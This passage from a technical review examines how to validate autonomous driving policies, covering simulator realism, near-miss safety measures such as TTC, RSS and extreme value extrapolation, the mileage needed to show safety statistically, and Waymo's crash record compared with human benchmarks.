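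For views close to the recorded ones, rendering errors seem to have little effect on average. *RealEngine* (2025) gave planners real and reconstructed images of the same moments and found a difference of only about 1% in PDM Score. The planner LTF also showed only a small loss when NAVSIM v2 made the same swap.

*RealEngine*'s figure is probably too favourable, though, because the comparison included only cases with a PDM Score above zero. If a planner drove safely on the real image but into a wall on the rendered one, the rendered run would score zero and the case would be excluded, even though such cases matter most in a safety test.

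The images also get worse as the car leaves the recorded path, because the cameras never captured the scene from there. This is a problem for closed-loop tests because a policy that is going wrong will leave that path. Poor images might then push the car further off course, causing a false alarm. They might also hide a pedestrian the car should have avoided, though a collision check that uses exact positions would still detect a hit.

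### Learned world models

A learned world model avoids some of these limits by generating the images itself. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that starts from one real camera frame and a simplified map of lanes and road users, then generates what the cameras would see as the car moves. The model can also change the weather or add an animal to the road.

The researchers ran four policies on 501 scenes for 20 seconds each, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, the reconstruction software that AlpaSim normally uses. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by how often they crashed or left the road. When the researchers replayed the same drives through both, the video was similarly realistic close to the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's video became much less realistic, while the realism of OmniDreams' video changed far less.

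The experiment compares two simulators, and none of the policies drove on a road. The matching ranking is therefore not direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, although the paper presents it as such. Three of the four policies are also the same model using four, two or one of its cameras, so we would expect almost any reasonable simulator to rank them in that order. The fourth policy was derived from OmniDreams itself.

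Another weakness is that a crash counted only if the car was within 4 m of the recorded path. This makes sense for NuRec, whose images are unreliable far from that path. But if a policy swerves 5 m off course and hits a wall, the crash isn't counted, so the rule favours policies that fail badly over ones that fail slightly.

Generated video also becomes less realistic as a run goes on. Fréchet video distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated video differ from those of real video, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. Failures late in a run are therefore weaker evidence of a problem with the policy than early ones.

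### The same policy in a simulator and on a road

The most direct way to check a simulator's scores is to have the same policy drive on a real road and in the simulator. In Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues' *Cam2Sim* (2026), a neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 m of a residential street in Munich at a steady 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator, including the parked cars, and had the same network drive there with two kinds of images.

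| Test | Runs that failed | Share of the street completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA's own images | 3 of 3 | 20–23% |
| Images reconstructed with Gaussian splatting | 0 of 3 | 100% |

CARLA's images caused a false alarm, since reconstructed images gave a better result with the same road layout and simulated car. Even with the reconstructed images, the simulated car was outside the real car's corridor 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average, which could matter a great deal next to a cyclist. The test also had no moving traffic and only three runs. If the true chance of failure were 50%, three successes in a row would still happen one time in eight.

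*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a more detailed comparison, made with a small model car on indoor tracks. The two driving systems were a network trained on about 180,000 real camera images and a conventional system with separate modules, which used a depth sensor to find obstacles.

Each system was tested in up to four ways: with the real car, in a full simulation, with the real car receiving simulated images, and with the real car receiving real images with simulated objects drawn in. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

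| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

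The simulator both overestimated and underestimated failures, even for the same network. On the hard course, the network failed every time in simulation and never in reality. In the unfamiliar room the results were reversed, probably because the simulated room lacked the visual clutter that confused the network. We therefore couldn't correct the scores by assuming that the simulator always slightly overestimates or always slightly underestimates failures.

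The hard course also shows that the simulator's images caused the failure. The network failed with simulated images even when the real car carried out its commands, so the simulated physics can't have been the cause. It succeeded once the images were mostly real.

The researchers bypassed the modular system's depth sensor and supplied the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both the real world and the simulator. Its earlier real-world failures had therefore come from misjudging where the obstacles were, and they had not appeared in the simulator because the sensor data there was perfect.

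### Vehicle physics

Errors in physics had less effect, but they were still substantial. When Lambertenghi and colleagues sent the same steering commands to the real and simulated cars, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% smaller than the real car's on left turns and 14% smaller on right turns. They suspect someone tuned the simulated car on right turns.

A simulated car that turns more sharply than the real one makes a policy look safer than it is when it has to swerve around an obstacle. It could also make the policy look worse than it is, because a steering command that keeps the real car in its lane might take the simulated one off the inside of the bend. Simulated brakes or tyres that work too well have a more predictable effect, since they make late reactions look safe. A full-size car on a wet road can differ from its model in many more ways than a toy car on a laboratory floor,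 so the modest role of physics in this study may not carry over.

A simulation that runs the original network on a powerful workstation usually makes the policy look safer than it is, because it misses the effects of the car's own computer. One participant in the company interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) explained that a network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware. Delays can matter too, since at 15 m/s an extra 0.1 seconds of computing means the car travels another 1.5 m before responding. Participants also said that simulators still reproduce shadows, reflections and unusual materials badly.

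### When simulation and road agree

The most encouraging road comparison is NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which ran a policy through reconstructions of 138 events at junctions and 75 on winding roads, all from real drives under the same policy. The correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. For closest distance at junctions, it was 0.995.

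They use this agreement to get more out of limited road testing. Let F be a measurement from the road and G the same measurement in simulation. The estimate of the road average is:

estimate = mean(F) − β × [mean(G on the road-tested events) − mean(G on extra simulated events)]

The factor β depends mainly on how strongly F and G are correlated. If the road-tested events happened to be easier than usual, their simulated distances will also be larger than those of the extra events, and the formula corrects for that. Adding 781 extra simulated junction events lowered the estimated average distance from 10.6 m to 9.6 m and reduced the estimate's variance by 83%. Road testing alone would have needed 807 events to be equally precise.

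This method works with an inaccurate simulator as long as its errors are consistent, and the road measurements show whether they are. For example, if the simulator put every other car 2 m too far away, the error would cancel in the subtraction. This seems a much better use of a simulator than trusting its scores directly.

Still, the correlation of 0.995 is limited evidence that the simulator is accurate. At a wide, quiet junction, the car stays far from other cars in both the simulator and reality, almost regardless of how the policy drives, so much of the agreement may come from the layout of each scene. The simulations also started from drives that the same policy had made, so the car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstructed images are best.

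Luo and colleagues also estimate averages, but stress that safety testing needs to measure the extremes separately. A simulator could match the average distance to other cars almost perfectly and still be wrong about the few collisions, where that distance is zero.

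## Do near-miss measures reveal danger before a crash?

A test that produces no crashes may still produce many close calls. Traffic engineers call these conflicts, meaning situations in which two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Recording a usable number of crashes at a single junction can take years, but recording enough conflicts may take only days. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes a safety pyramid, with a few fatal crashes at the top and progressively more injury crashes, minor crashes and near misses below. If the ratios between the layers stay constant, we can estimate the number of fatal crashes from the number of near misses.

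Near misses are not always proportional to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Its averages work out to roughly 300 to 4,300 hard-braking events per crash, depending on the state and the type of road. Hard braking is easier to observe than crashes, but no single ratio converts one count into the other.

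### Measuring a close call

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if both keep their current speed and heading. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in their speeds. NAVSIM's PDM Score uses TTC with a limit of 0.9 s.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car reaches that spot 1.2 s later, the PET is 1.2 s. PET is measured after both events have happened, so it needs no forecast but can't give a warning.

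Required deceleration, which *HERMES* (2026) describes as a more direct measure of the evasive action needed, is the gentlest braking that avoids a collision. If the car ahead holds its speed, the formula is:

a = (v_r − v_f)² / (2d)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and d the gap between them. A car closing a 1 m gap at 1 m/s and a car closing a 20 m gap at 20 m/s both have a TTC of 1 s. The first needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², but the second needs to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divides required deceleration by the car's braking capacity to get the Brake Threat Number. If this number is above 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

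To count conflicts, researchers have to decide how close is too close. *AgentDrive* (2026), a driving benchmark, sets its near-miss limit at a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.0 s and its unsafe limit at 0.5 s, while other researchers use 1.5 s. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on the danger limit for TTC values between 1.0 and 2.5 s, and that many encounters below 1.5 s end safely.

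Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, avoided this problem by looking for the moment when braking or steering could no longer have prevented a crash. A good measure should give a warning before then, and no warning on trips without a crash. They compared TTC with two other measures on a large set of simulated drives. Of the three, a measure that assumed the worst of other drivers caught the largest share of the dangerous moments, while the most accurate was one that assumed other cars would carry on as before while the tested car took evasive action.

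### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. One rule gives the distance a car needs in case the car ahead suddenly brakes:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

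- v_r and v_f are again the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward as it stops.

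Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 20 m behind one at 10 m/s. The TTC is 20/5 = 4 s, comfortably above any of the usual limits, and the required deceleration is only about 0.6 m/s². For RSS, take a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car. Then:

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 m

The car is 13.5 m too close under RSS, although its TTC doesn't indicate danger. The results differ because TTC assumes that the front car keeps its speed, while RSS assumes that it might brake hard at any moment. If the front car did brake hard, and the rear car reacted as badly as these parameters allow, they would collide at about 10 m/s. But if the rear car didn't accelerate before braking, and also braked at 8 m/s², it would stop nearly 5 m behind the front car.

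The difference is even greater if both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and are 5 m apart. They never collide at constant speed, so the TTC is infinite, but RSS requires a gap of 25.7 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following their rules will never hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than an assumed limit, B. A larger B extends the guarantee to harder braking but requires longer gaps. With an infinite B, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. The researchers therefore want regulators to help set the parameters. A car that violates the RSS distance has lost this guarantee, but we can't infer from the violation alone how likely a crash is.

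### Extrapolating to crashes

Extreme value theory offers a way to get a crash rate from near misses. Civil engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure must withstand over a long period, given a much shorter record. For driving, one common version works like this:

1. Record the lowest TTC in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters in which it fell below some threshold c, such as 1.5 s.
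3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to how far below c they went.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance of reaching a TTC of zero, which is a crash.
5. Multiply this chance by the number of conflicts per kilometre or per year.

The formula for the fourth step is:

P(crash, given a conflict) = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the conflicts spread below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get more extreme. With c = 1.5 s, σ = 0.4 s and ξ = −0.2, the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A car with one such conflict every 1,000 km would crash about once every million kilometres.

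The result is very sensitive to ξ. With ξ = −0.1, the chance rises to 1 in 110. With ξ = −0.3, the expression in brackets becomes negative, so the fitted curve ends before a TTC of zero and implies that crashes are impossible. Few data points determine ξ, because it depends on the most extreme conflicts, which are also the rarest.

The method also assumes that near misses and crashes come from one continuous process, so that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. That seems reasonable for a driver who usually brakes a little late and occasionally much too late, but less so if most crashes happen because the driver fell asleep. Near-miss data alone can't show whether the assumption holds, because a curve may fit all the near misses well and still be wrong about the crashes.

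### Predicted and observed crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, using a driver model that had learned from over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then extrapolated from the conflicts and compared the results with three years of police-reported crashes. Here are four of the five junctions, with all figures in crashes per year:

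| Junction | Recorded crashes | 95% interval for the true rate | Prediction, five separate fits averaged | Prediction, one fit to all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| D | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

With separate fits, the predictions fell inside the interval at all five junctions, but the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would have done the same. With a single fit to all the conflicts, only three predictions did. At junction B, the two approaches' predictions differ by a factor of nearly 180 on the same simulated traffic. At junction C, the single fit implies that crashes are impossible, yet the police recorded two in three years.

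Liu and colleagues' formula for the annual total also omits the number of conflicts per hour, so it covers only the first four steps above and then scales up by time. If there were many conflicts per hour, including them would greatly raise the predictions, perhaps well beyond the recorded rates.

The choice of simulated drivers mattered too. Two rule-based models, including the Intelligent Driver Model that nuPlan uses for its reactive cars, gave only zero or invalid predictions with default settings. Both keep safe distances by design, so their few close encounters don't resemble human ones. Counting the learned model's own crashes was no better, giving rates from zero to 47,304 a year. A single crash in five simulated hours scales up to 1,752 a year. A simulator can produce fairly realistic conflicts even when its crashes are very unrealistic.

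In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung extrapolated from 250,000 km of real driving by people and got a reasonable match with statistics for rear-end crashes. At the American rate for reported crashes given earlier, we would expect only about 0.3 crashes over that distance, too few to check the estimate against, so it had to be compared with statistics for drivers in general. Fitting only the most extreme events made the test drivers look much safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training, which may be right, but the check is less strict if both an average result and a much better one can count as credible.

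The choice of measure also affected the results. The Brake Threat Number gave much more believable crash rates than a measure unrelated to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. In a later simulation of cars cutting in, a version calculated with hindsight gave a quarter as many failures as one based on predictions of each car's motion.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to data from automated vehicles. Ali (2024), in *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety*, used sensor data from automated cars on a main road in Miami. Extrapolating from PET gave a reasonable estimate of past pedestrian crashes there. The estimate covered crashes involving any vehicle on that road, so the study supports using automated cars to observe traffic but provides little evidence about how safely they drive.

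*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies a similar method to Argoverse-2, a newer data set that deliberately overrepresents complicated encounters. The paper therefore presents its results as a measure of relative risk, not a prediction of observed crashes.

*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a developer needs to know. It uses the Brake Threat Number on field data from Volvo vehicles to estimate the mean time between failures of driving automation, with confidence intervals. Testing this method properly would require making such an estimate for a fleet and then measuring how often the fleet crashes. This should now be feasible for Waymo, whose driverless cars have driven enough for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to compare their crash rate with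 that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's cars.

### What a good near-miss record can hide

Li and colleagues found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjusting for road type and other features. If their model uses natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Hard-braking rates can help a city find dangerous roads, but a policy that brakes hard less often isn't necessarily safer, because a policy that fails to notice pedestrians won't brake hard for them.

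Some crashes have no near misses leading up to them. A policy might stop smoothly for every lorry except a rare kind of white trailer, which it mistakes for sky. The TTC falls to zero before the crash, but there are no earlier close calls with white trailers to reveal the danger. The assumption that conflicts and crashes form one continuous process fails here, because the recorded conflicts come from normal braking and the crash comes from a perception failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that "almost an accident" tracks real accidents in difficult, rare cases.

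The problem is worse if the car computes the measure from its own sensors. If it never detects a cyclist, it has no distance or speed to calculate a TTC from, so even a pass within centimetres isn't recorded as a near miss. Yan and colleagues assume that the tested car detects every surrounding vehicle. Åsljung notes that checking for missed objects requires a dependable reference sensor or something similar. Roadside cameras like those at the Beijing junctions could serve this purpose, but only where they are installed.

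Limits based on human driving may also be wrong for a machine. At 15 m/s, a car that responds in 0.5 s starts braking 15 m sooner than one that takes 1.5 s, so it may safely handle a gap too short for a person. The same policy may be dangerous at a distance that would be ample for a person if it misidentifies the object. *PRISMA* (2023) partly addresses this by simulating many ways a situation could develop, with a model of the automated system in control, and deriving the risk measure from the results. The measure then reflects the system's own abilities, as far as the model represents them correctly.

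A measure can also be learned from real crashes. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a risk score on pairs of moments, such as an early and a late moment in the same near-crash, where the later one should score higher. On two sets of recorded human driving, the score gave earlier warnings and fewer false alarms than standard measures. But it learned how dangerous situations develop when people drive, and they may develop differently when a neural network drives.

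Finally, a near-miss measure becomes less informative once developers train a policy on it. A policy rewarded for keeping TTC above 0.9 s can still follow another car at 5 m if it matches that car's speed. Training can also remove the mild conflicts that the extrapolation depends on without fixing the perception failures. The fitted curve would then predict far fewer crashes, even if the policy still drove into white trailers as often as before.

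## How many miles would show that a policy is safe?

An evaluator can count the car's crashes directly instead of extrapolating from near misses. This requires no theory of how near misses turn into collisions, but it takes a lot of driving.

### The rule of three

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number of crashes in n miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−λn). Suppose a car has driven n miles without a crash. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

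e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This shorthand is called the rule of three. After a million miles without a crash, we can rule out only crash rates above about three per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

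A safe car could easily fail this test. A car with exactly the human death rate has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. After a single death, the car would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. The random error in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so the 95% margin is 1.96/√x of the count. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for three kinds of failure:

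| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

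Road testing can therefore settle questions about ordinary crashes fairly quickly, but a test fleet can't settle the question of deaths before deployment.

The same rule applies to simulator tests. Suppose a policy completes all 220 routes of Bench2Drive without a collision. With one dangerous situation per route, the limit on its crash rate is 3/220, or about 1.4% per situation. A policy that crashes in 1 in 100 such situations still has an 11% chance of a perfect result. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the policy would have to pass 30,000 different routes. Running the same 220 routes again wouldn't help much, because the repeats contain no new situations. To convert the result into crashes per mile, we would also need to know how often such situations occur on real roads.

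### Counting what is already known

The rule of three uses only a car's mileage, but developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations and checks on the emergency braking system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to combine this evidence with mileage using conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and with few or no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor to state a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, a very low death rate. Their method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

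With no deaths so far, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal, or its rate is just above p, the limit we want to show it is below. In that case:

odds that the rate is below p = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

The researchers take p as the human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which gives these distances:

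| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the reduction depends on how confident the tester already is. In the last row, someone who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers doesn't need to test it at all. That confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They also propose looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound. It's hard to see what would justify even 90% confidence in such an extreme claim for a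 learned policy on its own.

A death also adds far more to the required mileage under this method. With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the formula's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a safe car is almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that this car isn't safe.

Like the rule of three, the method assumes a constant risk per mile. Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing a new version of the car needs. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough with 90% prior confidence, and version B replaces it. If we are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If we are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if we are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed.

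This last figure follows from the evidence allowed for each version, although it seems absurd. The assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met its goal, but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

### Disengagements

Developers that test with a human supervisor in the car often report disengagements, in which the supervisor takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so their rate per mile is easy to measure. But the rate is a poor measure of safety because it depends on the supervisor as well as the car.

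A nervous supervisor may take over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens not to cause a crash. Zhao and colleagues point out that supervision also changes as the car improves. A supervisor who has seen thousands of uneventful miles trusts the car more and watches less closely, so disengagements can fall faster than the danger does. A company can also reduce disengagements by telling its supervisors to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous.

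A falling trend also may not continue, because any single software update can make the car worse. In their earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo and found them useful for planning tests. But the models predict future disengagements from the past trend, and the prediction matters most just after an update, before there is any data on the new version.

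### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark built from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark.

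| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from the benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the crash counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. A bad benchmark could explain the whole difference in injury crashes only if it were 5.6 times too high. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference, because Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

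The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it rests on three crashes. Three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury, and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, with data to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes, against 38 expected. The next six months therefore added about 20 to the expected number and none to Waymo's. The cars may have improved, but missing police reports could explain some of this.

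### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate one. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure uses the national death rate for all roads and requires a record with no deaths.

In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study mentioned earlier, human drivers in four of Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, again without freeways. At that rough local rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's count implies at most three, because its most serious category includes deaths. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the true number is zero or one, but an average human driver could plausibly have had only two or three by chance. The record therefore doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars cause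 fewer deaths, though the large fall in serious crashes makes it likely.

### The IIHS study

The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is more independent, although it still uses Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Those reports include events as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, they kept 159, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

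The study's 68% reduction compares 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60–75%. The cities differ a lot:

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
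| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

The two sources disagree about San Francisco. It has the smallest clear reduction in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues (35%) but the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's own figures (90%). The studies count different crashes and also use very different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's figures. Waymo adds unreported crashes to its benchmark and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area.

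Waymo (2025) also notes that Californian police records miss many crashes that damage only property. The IIHS data are consistent with this, since 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The recorded human rate for all crashes in San Francisco is therefore probably too low, which would make Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

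Comparing Waymo's own injury rate with the lower human rate from IIHS is a harsh test, because Waymo counts every alleged injury, whereas the human rate includes only injuries in police records. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco and 55% lower overall. It's therefore hard to find a reasonable benchmark that removes the advantage, but the reduction could be anywhere from about half to more than four fifths.

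### Objections to the comparison

Philip Koopman, a professor who works on the safety of automated vehicles, has long criticised such comparisons. In October 2023, he told San Francisco officials in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles. Each company had then driven about 5 million in the city. Waymo has since passed 100 million miles, but Koopman still calls its claims overstated and expects it to be years before we know how safe robotaxis are at scale. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) also argues that we don't know.

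One objection is that the software keeps changing, so the record mixes many versions, most of which are no longer on the road. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few per version for firm conclusions, and that studies of other safety technology also combine different products. Still, about four fifths of the miles date from after 2024.

Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet now covers about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes across the whole fleet, Waymo would probably notice within a month. But at its past rate, the fleet would have a serious crash only about once every five months, so a version that doubled that rate could run for a long time before anyone could tell.

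Another objection is that Waymo's cars can ask a person at a remote centre for help in confusing situations, so the record describes the car and its support staff together. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. That is a fair answer for a passenger choosing a ride, but the record doesn't measure how the driving software would do without help.

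Many of the cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The result also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a measure of how people actually drive, but caution that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo gives the same justification and says that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims that compares its cars with recent human-driven models, which addresses the concern about old cars but not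 the one about drunk drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

The objection about new places is harder to answer because none of the cities has much snow and the comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also cite the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects new kinds of problem each time a fleet grows tenfold. This is plausible because a problem that arises once in 100 million miles has about a 1% chance of showing up in a company's first million miles, but would arise about twice a year at Waymo's current pace.

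Waymo argues that consistent results in existing cities give confidence in the process it uses to approve new ones. Atlanta provides some support, with 87% fewer injury crashes in Waymo's first 8.6 million miles there. But the results from Atlanta and the other cities in the record provide little evidence about how safe the cars would be in a snowy city, or how safe another company's cars are.

### Before deployment

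A fleet's record also reflects much more than its learned policy. In the usual design that Zhao and colleagues describe, machine learning does the core driving, while simpler safety subsystems monitor it and can stop the car. Crash counts don't separate the two, so a good record could come from a good policy or from a mediocre one whose mistakes the other subsystems often correct. The counts can also include crashes that the policy didn't cause. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a Waymo crash that happened because a wheel came off.

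Evidence from driverless miles comes too late for the decision to deploy. Waymo could collect 271 million driverless miles only because it had already judged its cars safe enough by other means. The company calls this record retrospective validation and says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether each release is ready. Test miles with a supervisor can't provide the same evidence before deployment, because the supervisor prevents some of the crashes that the test is meant to count.

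A new policy from the same company starts with no miles of its own. The old policy's record supports the new one only to the extent that we are confident the new one is no worse. In the example of versions A and B, the difference between 99% and 80% confidence is equivalent to about 150 million miles, and that confidence has to come from evidence other than the mileage.

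## Can simulation estimate the rate of events too rare to wait for?

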